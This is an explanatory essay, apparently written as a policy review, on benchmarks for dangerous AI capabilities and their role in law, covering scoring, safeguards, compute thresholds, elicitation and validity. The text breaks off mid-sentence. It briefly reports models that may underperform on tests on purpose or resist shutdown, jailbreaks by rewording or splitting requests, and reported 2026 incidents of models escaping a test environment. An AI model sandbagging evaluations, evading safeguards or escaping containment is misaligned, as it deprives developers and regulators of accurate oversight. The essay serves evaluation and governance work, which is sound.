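# Standardised benchmarks for dangerous AI capabilities and their use in regulation

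## What a dangerous-capability benchmark is

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed scoring rule, that measures whether an AI model can do something that could help cause large-scale harm. A task might be to answer written questions about chemistry relevant to weapons, or to break into a computer network in a closed test environment. AI companies, research groups and government institutes run these tests, mainly on the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models) and mainly before release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that companies and governments already base highly consequential release decisions partly on such evaluations. Whether a law could also rely on them depends a good deal on what a score consists of.

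Definitions of "large-scale" vary. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or disruption as grave as a war between states. The company Anthropic used a lower threshold of thousands of deaths in its 2023 safety policy, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents. Both definitions exclude everyday failings of AI, such as bias or wrong answers.

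### The parts of a benchmark

DualChem, which tests chemistry knowledge, illustrates the parts of a benchmark on a small scale. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* outlines DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The benchmark's tasks are 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the knowledge they test could help someone make useful materials or harmful ones.

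The harness is the software that connects the model to the tasks, supplying instructions, tools and memory during a test. For a written question, it does little more than send the prompt and collect the answer. For a hacking task, it typically gives the model a command line, returns the result of each command and ends the run when the model reaches a limit on time or text. Good tools can let a model complete tasks it would otherwise fail, so a score reflects both the model and the harness.

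Then comes the scoring rule. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer against a key, or check whether an attack on a test network worked. Longer answers need a rubric, and often a second AI model to apply it. The rule also has to settle what happens when the model attempts a task several times, and this choice matters more than it looks. Suppose a model solves a certain task on one attempt in five. Averaged over many attempts, it scores 20% on that task. A rule called pass@k gives credit if any one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and if the attempts are independent the expected score is

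$$1-(1-p)^k = 1-(0.8)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

for ten attempts. So the same model gets 20% or 89%, and a rule that demands success in most attempts would nearly always fail it. Which figure is relevant depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry all night, and who can see when an attack has worked, is in the position that pass@k describes. A novice who cannot tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one is closer to the average.

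A score also needs a human baseline for comparison. Without one, as *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explains, nobody can tell whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one. (The network joins nine countries and the European Union, and most of its members' testing bodies began as AI safety institutes.) The choice of test-takers matters too. If novices scored 15% and specialists 40%, a model scoring 30% would be well ahead of the novices, whom a regulator may worry about most, but still behind the specialists.

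The last part of a benchmark is the reported score. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem and found them generally about 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%. That 67% could be the model's accuracy on exactly these 600 questions, in which case the only noise comes from the model answering differently from one run to the next, or it could be an estimate of accuracy on the much larger pool of similar questions that someone might ask. In the second case, if the 600 are a random sample of the pool, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.33/600}$, or about 1.9 percentage points, and the true figure plausibly lies anywhere between 63% and 71%. A law that set a threshold at 65% would have to specify which of the two quantities it refers to. To estimate this kind of uncertainty, researchers at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, fitted a more elaborate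 statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three common benchmarks, and in many cases it quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Evaluators may want to know what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards hold. A capability test sets a task and records success or failure, for instance whether the model can find a flaw in a piece of software and write code that exploits it. A propensity test puts the model in a situation where it could act in several ways and records what it does. Shevlane and colleagues call such tests alignment evaluations and give the example of testing whether a model resists being shut down. A safeguard test sends requests that the model or its filters should block and counts how many get through. In April 2024, MLCommons, a consortium from industry and academia,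 released an early version of a benchmark similar to a safeguard test. Its members write in IEEE Spectrum that the benchmark simulates malicious, vulnerable and typical users across hazard categories such as violent crime and hate, and rates each response safe or unsafe.

The boundaries between these categories have shifted. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues counted a model's resistance to malicious users as part of its alignment, whereas the International Network lists safeguard testing and propensity evaluations as separate fields. The later division seems more useful to a regulator because the remedies differ. A company can replace a weak filter without changing the model, but this leaves the model's underlying capability intact.

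DualChem provides evidence about both capability and safeguards. Its accuracy figures measure capability. To test safeguards, Scale also looked at whether models answered questions that the models themselves had flagged as potentially dual-use, and in most cases they did. FedScoop reports that Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. A model could do badly on this safeguard test even if it knew very little chemistry.

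Evaluators usually run a capability test with the safeguards off, partly because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. A model that would answer 67% of the questions correctly, but refuses half of them at random, scores about 33% if refusals count as errors. But Bengio and colleagues report that people still get around state-of-the-art safeguards by rewording requests, splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, or modifying the model. Shevlane and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment.

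The developer can supply a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse, or switch off the filters around it. Outsiders without that help have to reword prompts until the refusals stop, or try to break the safeguards. The International Network asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off, justify the choice, and record any attempt to bypass them. Regulators need this information because safeguards alone may explain why two scores for the same model differ.

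Testing a model without its safeguards overstates the danger of the product people can buy, so a second assessment is needed. Company safety frameworks commonly require a capability evaluation before any mitigations are applied, then an analysis of the risk that remains once they are in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, cites OpenAI's finding that versions of its research assistant "deep research" without mitigations were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A test of the finished product alone might have shown only that the model declined to answer, leaving OpenAI to guess how much of the model's safety depended on those refusals.

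### Other methods, and what standardising adds

Benchmarks are one of several ways to test for dangerous capabilities. Another is expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model to find weaknesses, changing their approach as they learn how it behaves. This finds worst cases that no fixed list of questions would contain. But the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use, and Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who doubt whether the results are reproducible at all. Even when a red team finds no weaknesses, the model may still have some.

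Trials with human participants measure uplift, the difference a model makes to people's performance on a task. One group uses the model, another uses existing tools such as internet search, and evaluators compare how far each group gets. This method comes closest to testing what legislators fear, which is that someone will succeed with a model's help where they would otherwise have failed. But recruiting and supervising participants takes time, and a new model may be released before the trial ends.

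Incident monitoring collects cases of harm or near-harm from actual use, so its evidence isn't artificial. But it can only record events after they happen, as with the 2026 reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face.

Developers combine these methods. According to METR, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested the model on automating part of the laboratory work, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Benchmarks appeal mainly because they are the cheapest of these methods to repeat. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommends automated benchmarks to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but says they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. The International Network sees them as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review,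 and warns that automation draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily mark.

A standardised benchmark gives every developer's model the same tasks, conditions and scoring. Without one, results are hard to compare because company frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they test, and how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. A "high" rating from one company may not mean the same as a "high" rating from another. A common test can also keep its questions secret from anyone with a stake in the results. NIST announced a programme along these lines in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that the purpose is to test models on data they have never been exposed to and so cannot have memorised. The programme begins with models that handle both images and text, so it is more a template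 for dangerous-capability testing than an example of it.

"The same conditions" is harder to define than "the same questions". A prompt that works well for one model may confuse another, and identical wording would then understate what the second can do. The International Network keeps the scoring constant in every case but lets prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do, as it generally is for a dangerous-capability benchmark. The standard would then have to specify how much effort goes into getting each model's best performance, rather than the exact wording of the prompt.

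### Four jobs for a score

A regulator could put a benchmark score to use in four ways.

1. It could bring a model within a law's scope. Some current rules use the computing power spent on training for this purpose, and Bengio and colleagues note that such thresholds may lose their grip as developers improve models by spending more computation when the model runs. A capability score would replace the proxy with the thing itself, or at least with a closer proxy.

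2. It could trigger further duties for a model that the law already covers, such as stronger protection against theft or closer monitoring of users. Companies' "if-then" commitments have this form, and so, in outline, do the risk tiers in the code of practice under the EU AI Act.

3. It could serve as a condition of release, or as the basis of a certificate. Shevlane and colleagues went further back in the process and suggested that in a mature regime even a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator.

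4. It could simply inform the authority, which would weigh it with other evidence. DualChem has this role. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company builds the test and the government makes the policy decisions.

The same benchmark might serve any of these purposes, but some require it to be more reliable than others. An official who considers a score alongside other evidence can discount it if it seems doubtful, but nobody can do so if the statute ties the consequence directly to the score.

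### From the 2023 proposals to government use

Benchmarks long predate concern about dangerous capabilities. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how machine learning researchers came to measure progress by giving each model a single score on a dataset. Developers wanted high scores, but they have a reason to want low ones once a high score brings legal burdens. Many of the difficulties with using benchmarks in regulation start from this change in incentives.

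The proposal by Shevlane and colleagues in May 2023 had authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and policy institutes. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to spread copies of itself, and recommended using test results to inform decisions about training, deployment, security and disclosure. Specialists broadly supported such testing. In a survey of governance experts that year, cited by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, pre-deployment risk assessment and dangerous-capability evaluations ranked as the top two of fifty possible policies. But capacity to carry them out was limited. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could name only six outside organisations working on such risks, and proposed an international consortium to coordinate them.

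Companies moved first, with the earliest framework of the kind METR had proposed appearing in September 2023. *ANCHOR* lists five risk domains in which researchers tested Google's Gemini models in 2024: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had published one, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. Most of the thresholds describe in words what a model could help someone do. Only xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores, so company practice gives regulators little precedent for a numerical trigger.

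Governments began to adopt the method seriously in 2026. NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January, and the International Network published its own in July. At the start of August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The institutions behind the tests are not fully settled. CAISSI has no permanent head and an annual budget of 10 million dollars, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press reporting in El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. It has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August Congress began to ask why.

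## Deciding whether a benchmark should carry a legal consequence

A law about dangerous AI models needs a measurable criterion for which models it covers. The usual choice so far is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The presumption brings duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, which the July 2026 amendment to the Act did not postpone (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A recital to the Act also says that benchmarks should supplement the compute figure. Legislators have therefore already accepted some role for benchmarks in the law, and the open question is how much should depend on them.

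### The case for benchmarks

Compute measures what went into a model, whereas a benchmark measures what the model can do. Two developers who spend the same compute can get quite different models if one of them has better training data. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) make this point in *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, one of several external studies that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published as the opinions of their authors. They suggest deciding whether a model is among the most advanced by combining its results on about six public tests of academic knowledge, mathematics and programming. The combined score is

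$$\text{Score}=\sum_i c_i\,\frac{x_i-m_i}{s_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the model's result on test $i$, and $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the average and the spread of results on that test across a table of existing models. The weights $c_i$ come from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combination of tests on which the models in the table differ most. The regulator then picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as its example.

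This method puts all models on one scale, which separate company reports cannot do. If the regulator publishes the tests, the weights and the reference model, a company can also work out its position before release. An outsider with access to the model can rerun the tests and check the company's answer.

The method is also cheap. Hobbhahn and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a test is too expensive if it costs more than 1,000 dollars to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. For a programming test with 500 tasks, they recommend using only 50. Expert red-teaming is slower and costs more, as Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* noted in January 2025.

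However, the tests in this basket measure general ability, and a model that does well at mathematics and programming may not be able to help with a weapon. The basket is therefore still a proxy for danger, though a closer one than compute. A benchmark of weapons-related chemistry or network intrusion would be closer still.

### Where compute does better

The main weakness of benchmarks as a legal trigger is that their results come late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, accepts that tying scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct, but points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. They can estimate its training compute earlier. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate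 that a developer knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will exceed the compute threshold. Earlier notice matters if the danger could arise before release, for instance because someone steals the model from a poorly protected server.

Outsiders can also check compute without seeing the model, since cloud providers record how much their customers use. Compute is also hard to game, because, as Erben and colleagues argue, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold ends up with a less capable model under current training methods. Cheating on a benchmark carries no such penalty, since ordinary customers would hardly notice if a company trained its model to fail a test of weapons chemistry.

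But compute has become a worse guide to ability. Developers now use more computation when the model runs and train on data generated by other models, and it is often unclear which of these operations belong in the total. Algorithms are also becoming more efficient, so a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations next year will probably be more capable than one trained with $10^{25}$ today. To catch a fixed level of ability, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold. Yet Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to $10^{26}$, because the present figure would cover more models than a regulator can examine, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They see compute as a way to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and do not recommend using it to track how capable each one is.

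Benchmarks also go out of date. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that relying fully on benchmarks would leave companies without legal certainty, because models soon reach the top of the scale and new tests keep replacing old ones. It still asks for a capability-based option alongside compute.

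That combination seems right to me as a matter of design, and it needs no verdict on which measure is better overall.

 

A regulator can use compute to decide which models to look at before they exist, and a benchmark to decide which duties apply once they do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly concludes that compute thresholds and capability thresholds serve different functions and cannot replace each other. Regulators can also use each measure to detect cheating on the other. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for the compute its developer has declared.

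### Gaming, immature science and deployment

Advance notice makes a benchmark fair to developers, but it also helps any company that wants a low score. Such a company could make little effort during the test or train the model to do badly on it. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public tests so that companies can assess themselves, but also suggest that the authority keep hidden test sets to catch deliberate underperformance. These aims conflict because a company cannot assess itself on questions it has never seen. A workable compromise is to publish the subject matter, scoring rule, threshold and some sample questions, but keep the actual test questions secret. Companies could then estimate their scores fairly well, though not exactly.

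Another objection is that the science is too immature to support legal duties. Bengio and colleagues report that many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, for example because a model can pick the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. This shows that a benchmark can fail to detect a large change in behaviour, but the experiment concerned everyday errors, not weapons, so it is weak evidence of how well a chemistry test predicts help with a chemical attack.

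The usual reply is that waiting for better science is also risky, because models may become dangerous before the tests become reliable. This is a good reason to use imperfect tests where mistakes are easy to correct, but a much weaker reason to let such a test decide on its own whether a company may release a model. Hobbhahn and colleagues sensibly say that any policy using their method should allow better techniques to replace it, and they recommend updating the tests and thresholds every six months. Few legislatures could keep to that timetable, so the statute would have to leave the choice of test to an agency.

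Critics also point out that danger depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), also from the Joint Research Centre's set of external studies, addresses use by proposing a "reach" trigger, under which providers above certain thresholds would report how widely people use their models. Reach is a good guide to harms that grow with the audience, such as mass manipulation, but a poor guide to biological weapons risk, where one capable user may be enough. Deployment can also change suddenly if someone steals the model or its developer releases it for public download, so regulators still need to know what the model can do without its safeguards when they assess the gravest misuse risks.

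### What a failed test proves

The most serious objection concerns models that show no dangerous capability when tested. For some years companies treated such results as a reason to release a model. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that they implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify safety, reasoning that a model that fails a biology quiz could hardly help anyone make a weapon. That argument is now much weaker because models have improved. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards after they could not rule out that new models had crossed a capability threshold. But the reasoning was doubtful even when scores were low.

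Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested with a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. It describes a model that failed nearly all of a set of software-exploitation tasks in one study, then succeeded at most of them when other researchers gave the same model a better harness.

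How much a failure proves depends on the quality of the tester's elicitation. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and let $e$ be the probability that the tester would bring it out if it were there. If a model without the capability always fails, then after a failed test the probability that the model is capable after all is

$$\frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e)+(1-p)}$$

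Suppose that the probability $p$ that a model has a dangerous capability is 50% before testing, and that $e$ is the chance that a tester would find the capability if it were there. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9% when $e$ is 90%, but only to about 41% when $e$ is 30%. A test that finds nothing is therefore some evidence of safety, and can be strong evidence. However, nobody has a principled way to measure $e$, as Barnett and Thiergart stress, and a developer who wants a low score has a strong incentive to overstate it.

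For misuse, the regulator doesn't need an upper bound on the capability if the tester is better at drawing it out than any likely attacker. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without refusal training or permission to train it further on the dangerous task, though these disappear if the model leaks. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle outdo amateurs, but doubt that they could match a hostile state. They are more pessimistic about a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester had found, or underperform in tests on purpose.

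Success on a benchmark proves that the model can do the task tested, which is only a stand-in for the harm. A model might answer every question about laboratory work correctly and still be of little use to a novice at the bench, so a benchmark can flag harmless models.

### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a legal remedy in *Declare and Justify* (2024). A developer who relies on test results to argue that a model is safe would have to publish the assumptions behind the argument and justify them, and outside experts would review the justification. For an existing model there are three main assumptions:

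- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that cannot do the test tasks cannot do the dangerous task either.
- The evaluators have made enough effort to bring out what the model can do.

It is easy to overlook that a model may fail a test and still be able to cause the harm in another way. Suppose a hacking test requires the model to write an attack program from scratch. A model that fails might still break into a network by adapting a program that someone else has published. The test result would then support a claim of safety only if the developer could show that the model could not break in this way either.

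Developers who use today's results to argue that the next model will be safe to train must also assume that a milder ability will appear before the dangerous one, and early enough for someone to notice it in time. Barnett and Thiergart argue that researchers have no reliable way to establish either assumption.

Under the proposal, regulators could halt development if a developer's justifications for its assumptions were inadequate. Its proponents also hold that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified, especially for models acting autonomously. If they are right, applying the rule strictly would stop much of the work on frontier models now. Some readers will see this as the correct result and others as a reason to reject the rule. Even without the power to halt development, a regulator could require developers to state their assumptions with every score, and use those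 statements to decide how much weight each score deserves. The burden on developers would be small, and a company that had made only a feeble attempt at elicitation would have to put that on record.

### Screening and certifying

The same error rate can be acceptable for one legal purpose and unacceptable for another. Suppose a regulator is considering 50 models, 5 of them dangerous, and has a benchmark that flags 80% of the dangerous models and clears 80% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented and exclude the statistical noise in each score.

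| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Total | 13 | 37 | 50 |

Only 4 of the 13 flagged models, or about 31%, are dangerous. The figure is low mostly because dangerous models are rare, rather than because the test is bad. There are nine harmless models for every dangerous one, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than correct flags.

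Suppose first that a flag leads to a closer review by experts. The regulator has 13 models to review instead of 50, and 4 of the 5 dangerous ones are among them. The developers of the nine harmless models lose some time and money before the experts clear them. The missed model could do harm, but the regulator can limit that harm if the law lets it call in a model for other reasons, such as an incident or a tip from an employee. The regulator could also lower the threshold. If a lower threshold caught all 5 dangerous models but cleared only 60% of the harmless ones, the experts would have 23 models to review, and the extra work may be worthwhile.

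Now suppose that the same result decides who gets a release certificate. Nine harmless models stay off the market without further review. One dangerous model goes on sale with official approval, which may lead customers and other authorities to relax their own checks. Of the 37 certificates, 36 (97%) go to harmless models, but the share would be 90% even if the regulator certified every model without testing any. If the harm is a mass-casualty attack, one mistaken certificate could outweigh the benefit of all the others. Nobody can recall the dangerous model if its developer has published it for download.

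A dangerous model that the benchmark misses also has a different legal status under the screening rule than under a certificate. Under the screening rule, the model has avoided only one automatic review, and its developer has no official finding to rely on. A certificate treats the failure to find a capability as a finding that the model is safe, which is the conclusion that such a failure supports least well.

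### Vanschoren's two triggers and two tiers

A regulator can reduce its dependence on any one test by combining several. Vanschoren (2025) recommends this for the EU in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. The study is from the same Joint Research Centre collection, and its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. He proposes a "dual trigger", under which regulators would classify a model as posing systemic risk based on both its general capabilities and its results on safety benchmarks. He uses the term "safety benchmarks" broadly, to include tests of hacking ability and of whether a model resists harmful requests. He would add them because a model can be well behind the frontier in general ability and still be dangerous in a particular field.

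Running every test on every model would be expensive, so Vanschoren divides the tests into two tiers. All general-purpose models would take a cheap set of general capability tests, together with quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored below a minimum would generally need no further testing unless the quick checks raised concerns. Models above the minimum would take targeted tests for risks such as cyberattack and chemical or biological weapons, as would any model meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the minimum. Vanschoren does not expect the scores to be enough on their own, and he regards red-teaming by human experts as indispensable.

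The effect of using two tests as triggers depends on whether a model has to fail one of them or both. Suppose the same 50 models also take a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If failing either test is enough to flag a model, the pair catches 96% of the dangerous models, or 4.8 of the 5 on average, but also flags about 16 harmless ones. If a model has to fail both, the pair flags only about 2 harmless models but catches just 3.2 of the 5 dangerous ones. Real tests would probably miss some of the same dangerous models, so the gain from flagging a model on either test would be smaller than this.

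Vanschoren wants the dual trigger to catch models that look unremarkable on general tests, which favours the first arrangement, but his tiers work more like the second. A model that scores low in the first tier usually never reaches the targeted tests, so those tests cannot catch a dangerous model that the first tier missed. The quick checks reduce this problem for manipulation and loss of control, but the first tier has no equivalent for weapons or hacking. A small model trained heavily on attack software but mediocre at everything else could therefore miss the targeted tests unless its developer declared a sensitive use. Adding a short test for each of these risks to the first tier would narrow the gap, but every small developer would have to pay for the extra testing, and the regulator would have to share sensitive questions with many more people.

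## Choosing what the benchmark measures

Vanschoren's tiers only work if somebody has written a good test for each risk. Whoever writes the test has to start by describing the harm, because otherwise nobody can check that the test measures the right thing. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the instability of American export controls on AI to a missing definition. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its controls on advanced chips into a wider regime based on compute. Within four months it said it would withdraw the regime, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. The paper argues that officials had never specified the "weaponization" that the rules should prevent, so the department could announce the withdrawal without showing that the danger had changed. The paper criticises compute thresholds, but regulators who use a benchmark can also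 end up focusing on the score instead of the harm it was meant to measure.

The proposed definition covers the deliberate use of AI to cause harm and the immediate capability to do so, for harms ranging from new pathogens to targeted propaganda. Such breadth may suit a statute, but a test-writer needs a much narrower definition.

### From a harm to a task

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on the practices of the large AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, describes how evaluators turn a broad risk into a test. With the help of specialists, they write a detailed scenario of how the harm could happen and look for the "bottleneck", the obstacle that currently stops most people. They then test whether the model removes it.

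A cyberattack scenario, for example, has to specify the attacker, the target and the result, such as a small criminal group with ordinary IT skills shutting down a city's water supplier for a week. "AI-enabled cybercrime" would be too broad, since it also covers better-written scam emails, which require a different ability.

The next step is to split the attack into stages. The group has to find a weakness, get into the network, spread to the important systems without setting off alarms, and then disrupt them. Suppose that its chances of managing each stage, once it has managed the one before, are 60%, 50%, 2% and 50%. These numbers are invented. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

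$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.003$$

or 0.3%. A model that made the first stage certain would raise this only to 0.5%. A model that raised the third stage from 2% to 40% would raise it to 6%, twenty times the original figure. The third stage is the bottleneck, and a benchmark for this scenario should test for help with it.

Attackers have different bottlenecks. A state hacking unit already employs people who can spread through a network unnoticed, but it may be limited by how many hours they can work. A test for this kind of attacker would have to measure how much skilled labour the model saves.

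Evaluators then define the ability that would remove the obstacle. Here it might be the ability to move through an unfamiliar network undetected while working for someone who cannot correct the model's mistakes. Finally, they write tasks that cannot be done without that ability. For example, they can put the model in a closed test network with live monitoring and give no credit if it sets off an alarm. A written quiz about monitoring software would be easier to mark, but a model could pass it and still be very bad at staying hidden.

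A benchmark task should require as few skills as possible beyond the one it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% required answers in a structured format, which can itself cause a model to fail. It recommends testing such secondary skills separately, or allowing retries, so that formatting errors are not mistaken for a lack of ability.

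Reusing material written for another purpose causes subtler problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so the results would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. Cyber evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these exercises reproduce only limited aspects of real attacks.

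### Relative and bottleneck assessments

Working from a scenario to a task produces what the forum calls a bottleneck assessment. A relative assessment skips most of those steps. The evaluator runs the new model and an older one on the same tests and compares their scores. If the new model does consistently worse than a model that the developer judged safe to release without safeguards, the developer infers that the new one is safe too. If it does about as well as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can apply the same ones. The reference-model rule that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU has the same structure, but they use it to decide which models the law covers.

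Comparing a new model's scores with those of an older model is quick, and may be enough for a model well behind the frontier. But the inference depends on the original judgement about the older model being sound. It can also fail when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, that the old tests never covered. The forum warns that comparisons become less reliable near a level of concern, where a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in danger. Small increases can also add up. If each model may score two points above its predecessor without further review, the fifth successor can score ten points above the model that experts examined. A regulator should therefore fix the reference model and change it only after a new examination.

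A bottleneck assessment doesn't depend on an older model. If the model lacks the critical ability, the obstacle stays in place even if anyone can download the model. The weakness is that experts may choose the wrong bottleneck, in which case a failed test proves little. The forum adds that an attacker might combine two models that each fail on their own, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out. New tools can also allow a model that fails the test now to pass it later.

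The forum suggests using a relative assessment first, for models behind the frontier, and then a bottleneck assessment where the comparison can't settle the matter. Where no bottleneck remains, it recommends a threat simulation, in which people using the model, or the model alone, attempt a safe version of a large part of the scenario. For a regulator, the relative assessment is suited to screening, and the bottleneck assessment is the better basis for imposing duties because its result concerns a specific harm.

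### Checking that the test measures the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and an AI model's ability to assist a cyberattack is similarly difficult to observe.

Expert review is the usual first check. Specialists can judge whether the tasks cover the important parts of the ability, and whether a model could pass without having it. The review works best if they see the scenario as well as the questions, since an accurate, difficult question can still be unrelated to the scenario's bottleneck.

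Human baselines offer a less subjective check. If security professionals score no better than computing students on a test of network intrusion, the test probably measures something else. The comparison requires fair conditions, and the forum lists internet access, time allowed, performance incentives and level of expertise as factors that affect a baseline.

Many benchmarks have not had even these checks. Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists examine benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline. While 78.2% defined what they were measuring, almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". These percentages are approximate, since average agreement on the 46 papers that two people reviewed was 0.52, on a scale where 0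 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They also describe academic benchmarks in general, few of which test for dangerous capabilities.

### Danger scores and general ability

The remaining check is whether a score reflects anything beyond general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran this check on a large scale. They gave 26 chat models ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results into one capabilities score per model using principal component analysis, which Hobbhahn and colleagues later used too. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ran safety benchmarks on the models and calculated the Spearman correlation between each benchmark and the capabilities score. This correlation compares only the order in which two tests rank the models, and ranges from 100% for identical orders to −100%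 for reversed orders.

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 82.2% for a test of ethical knowledge and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could raise such scores just by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which is the "safetywashing" of the paper's title. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards, was negatively correlated with general capability, at between −28.4% and −42.8%. Plausible arguments about which benchmarks would track general capability were often wrong, which is a reason not to rely on expert review alone.

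The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, which gave models with more hazardous knowledge lower scores on WMDP. These scores had correlations with general capability of −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. They concluded that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, since making a model more capable makes its score worse.

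A regulator would worry instead that the benchmark adds little to a measure of general ability. With the sign reversed, the figures mean that models ranked nearly the same by hazardous knowledge as by general ability. Two ordinary capability benchmarks agreed less closely, at 67.5% on average. Training compute, the proxy that a danger benchmark is supposed to improve on, had a correlation of −91.1% with the biology score among the models whose compute the researchers could estimate.

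WMDP could still be valid, because hazardous knowledge may really grow with general ability. The 26 models also ranged from very small to fairly large, and most knowledge tests will rank models similarly over such a wide range. The rankings might differ more for a regulator comparing a few frontier models of similar strength, and those models are much more capable than any in the 2024 study.

What a danger benchmark adds is the exceptions. Let $x_j$ be model $j$'s danger score and $\hat{x}(g_j)$ the score that its general ability $g_j$ would predict. The gap

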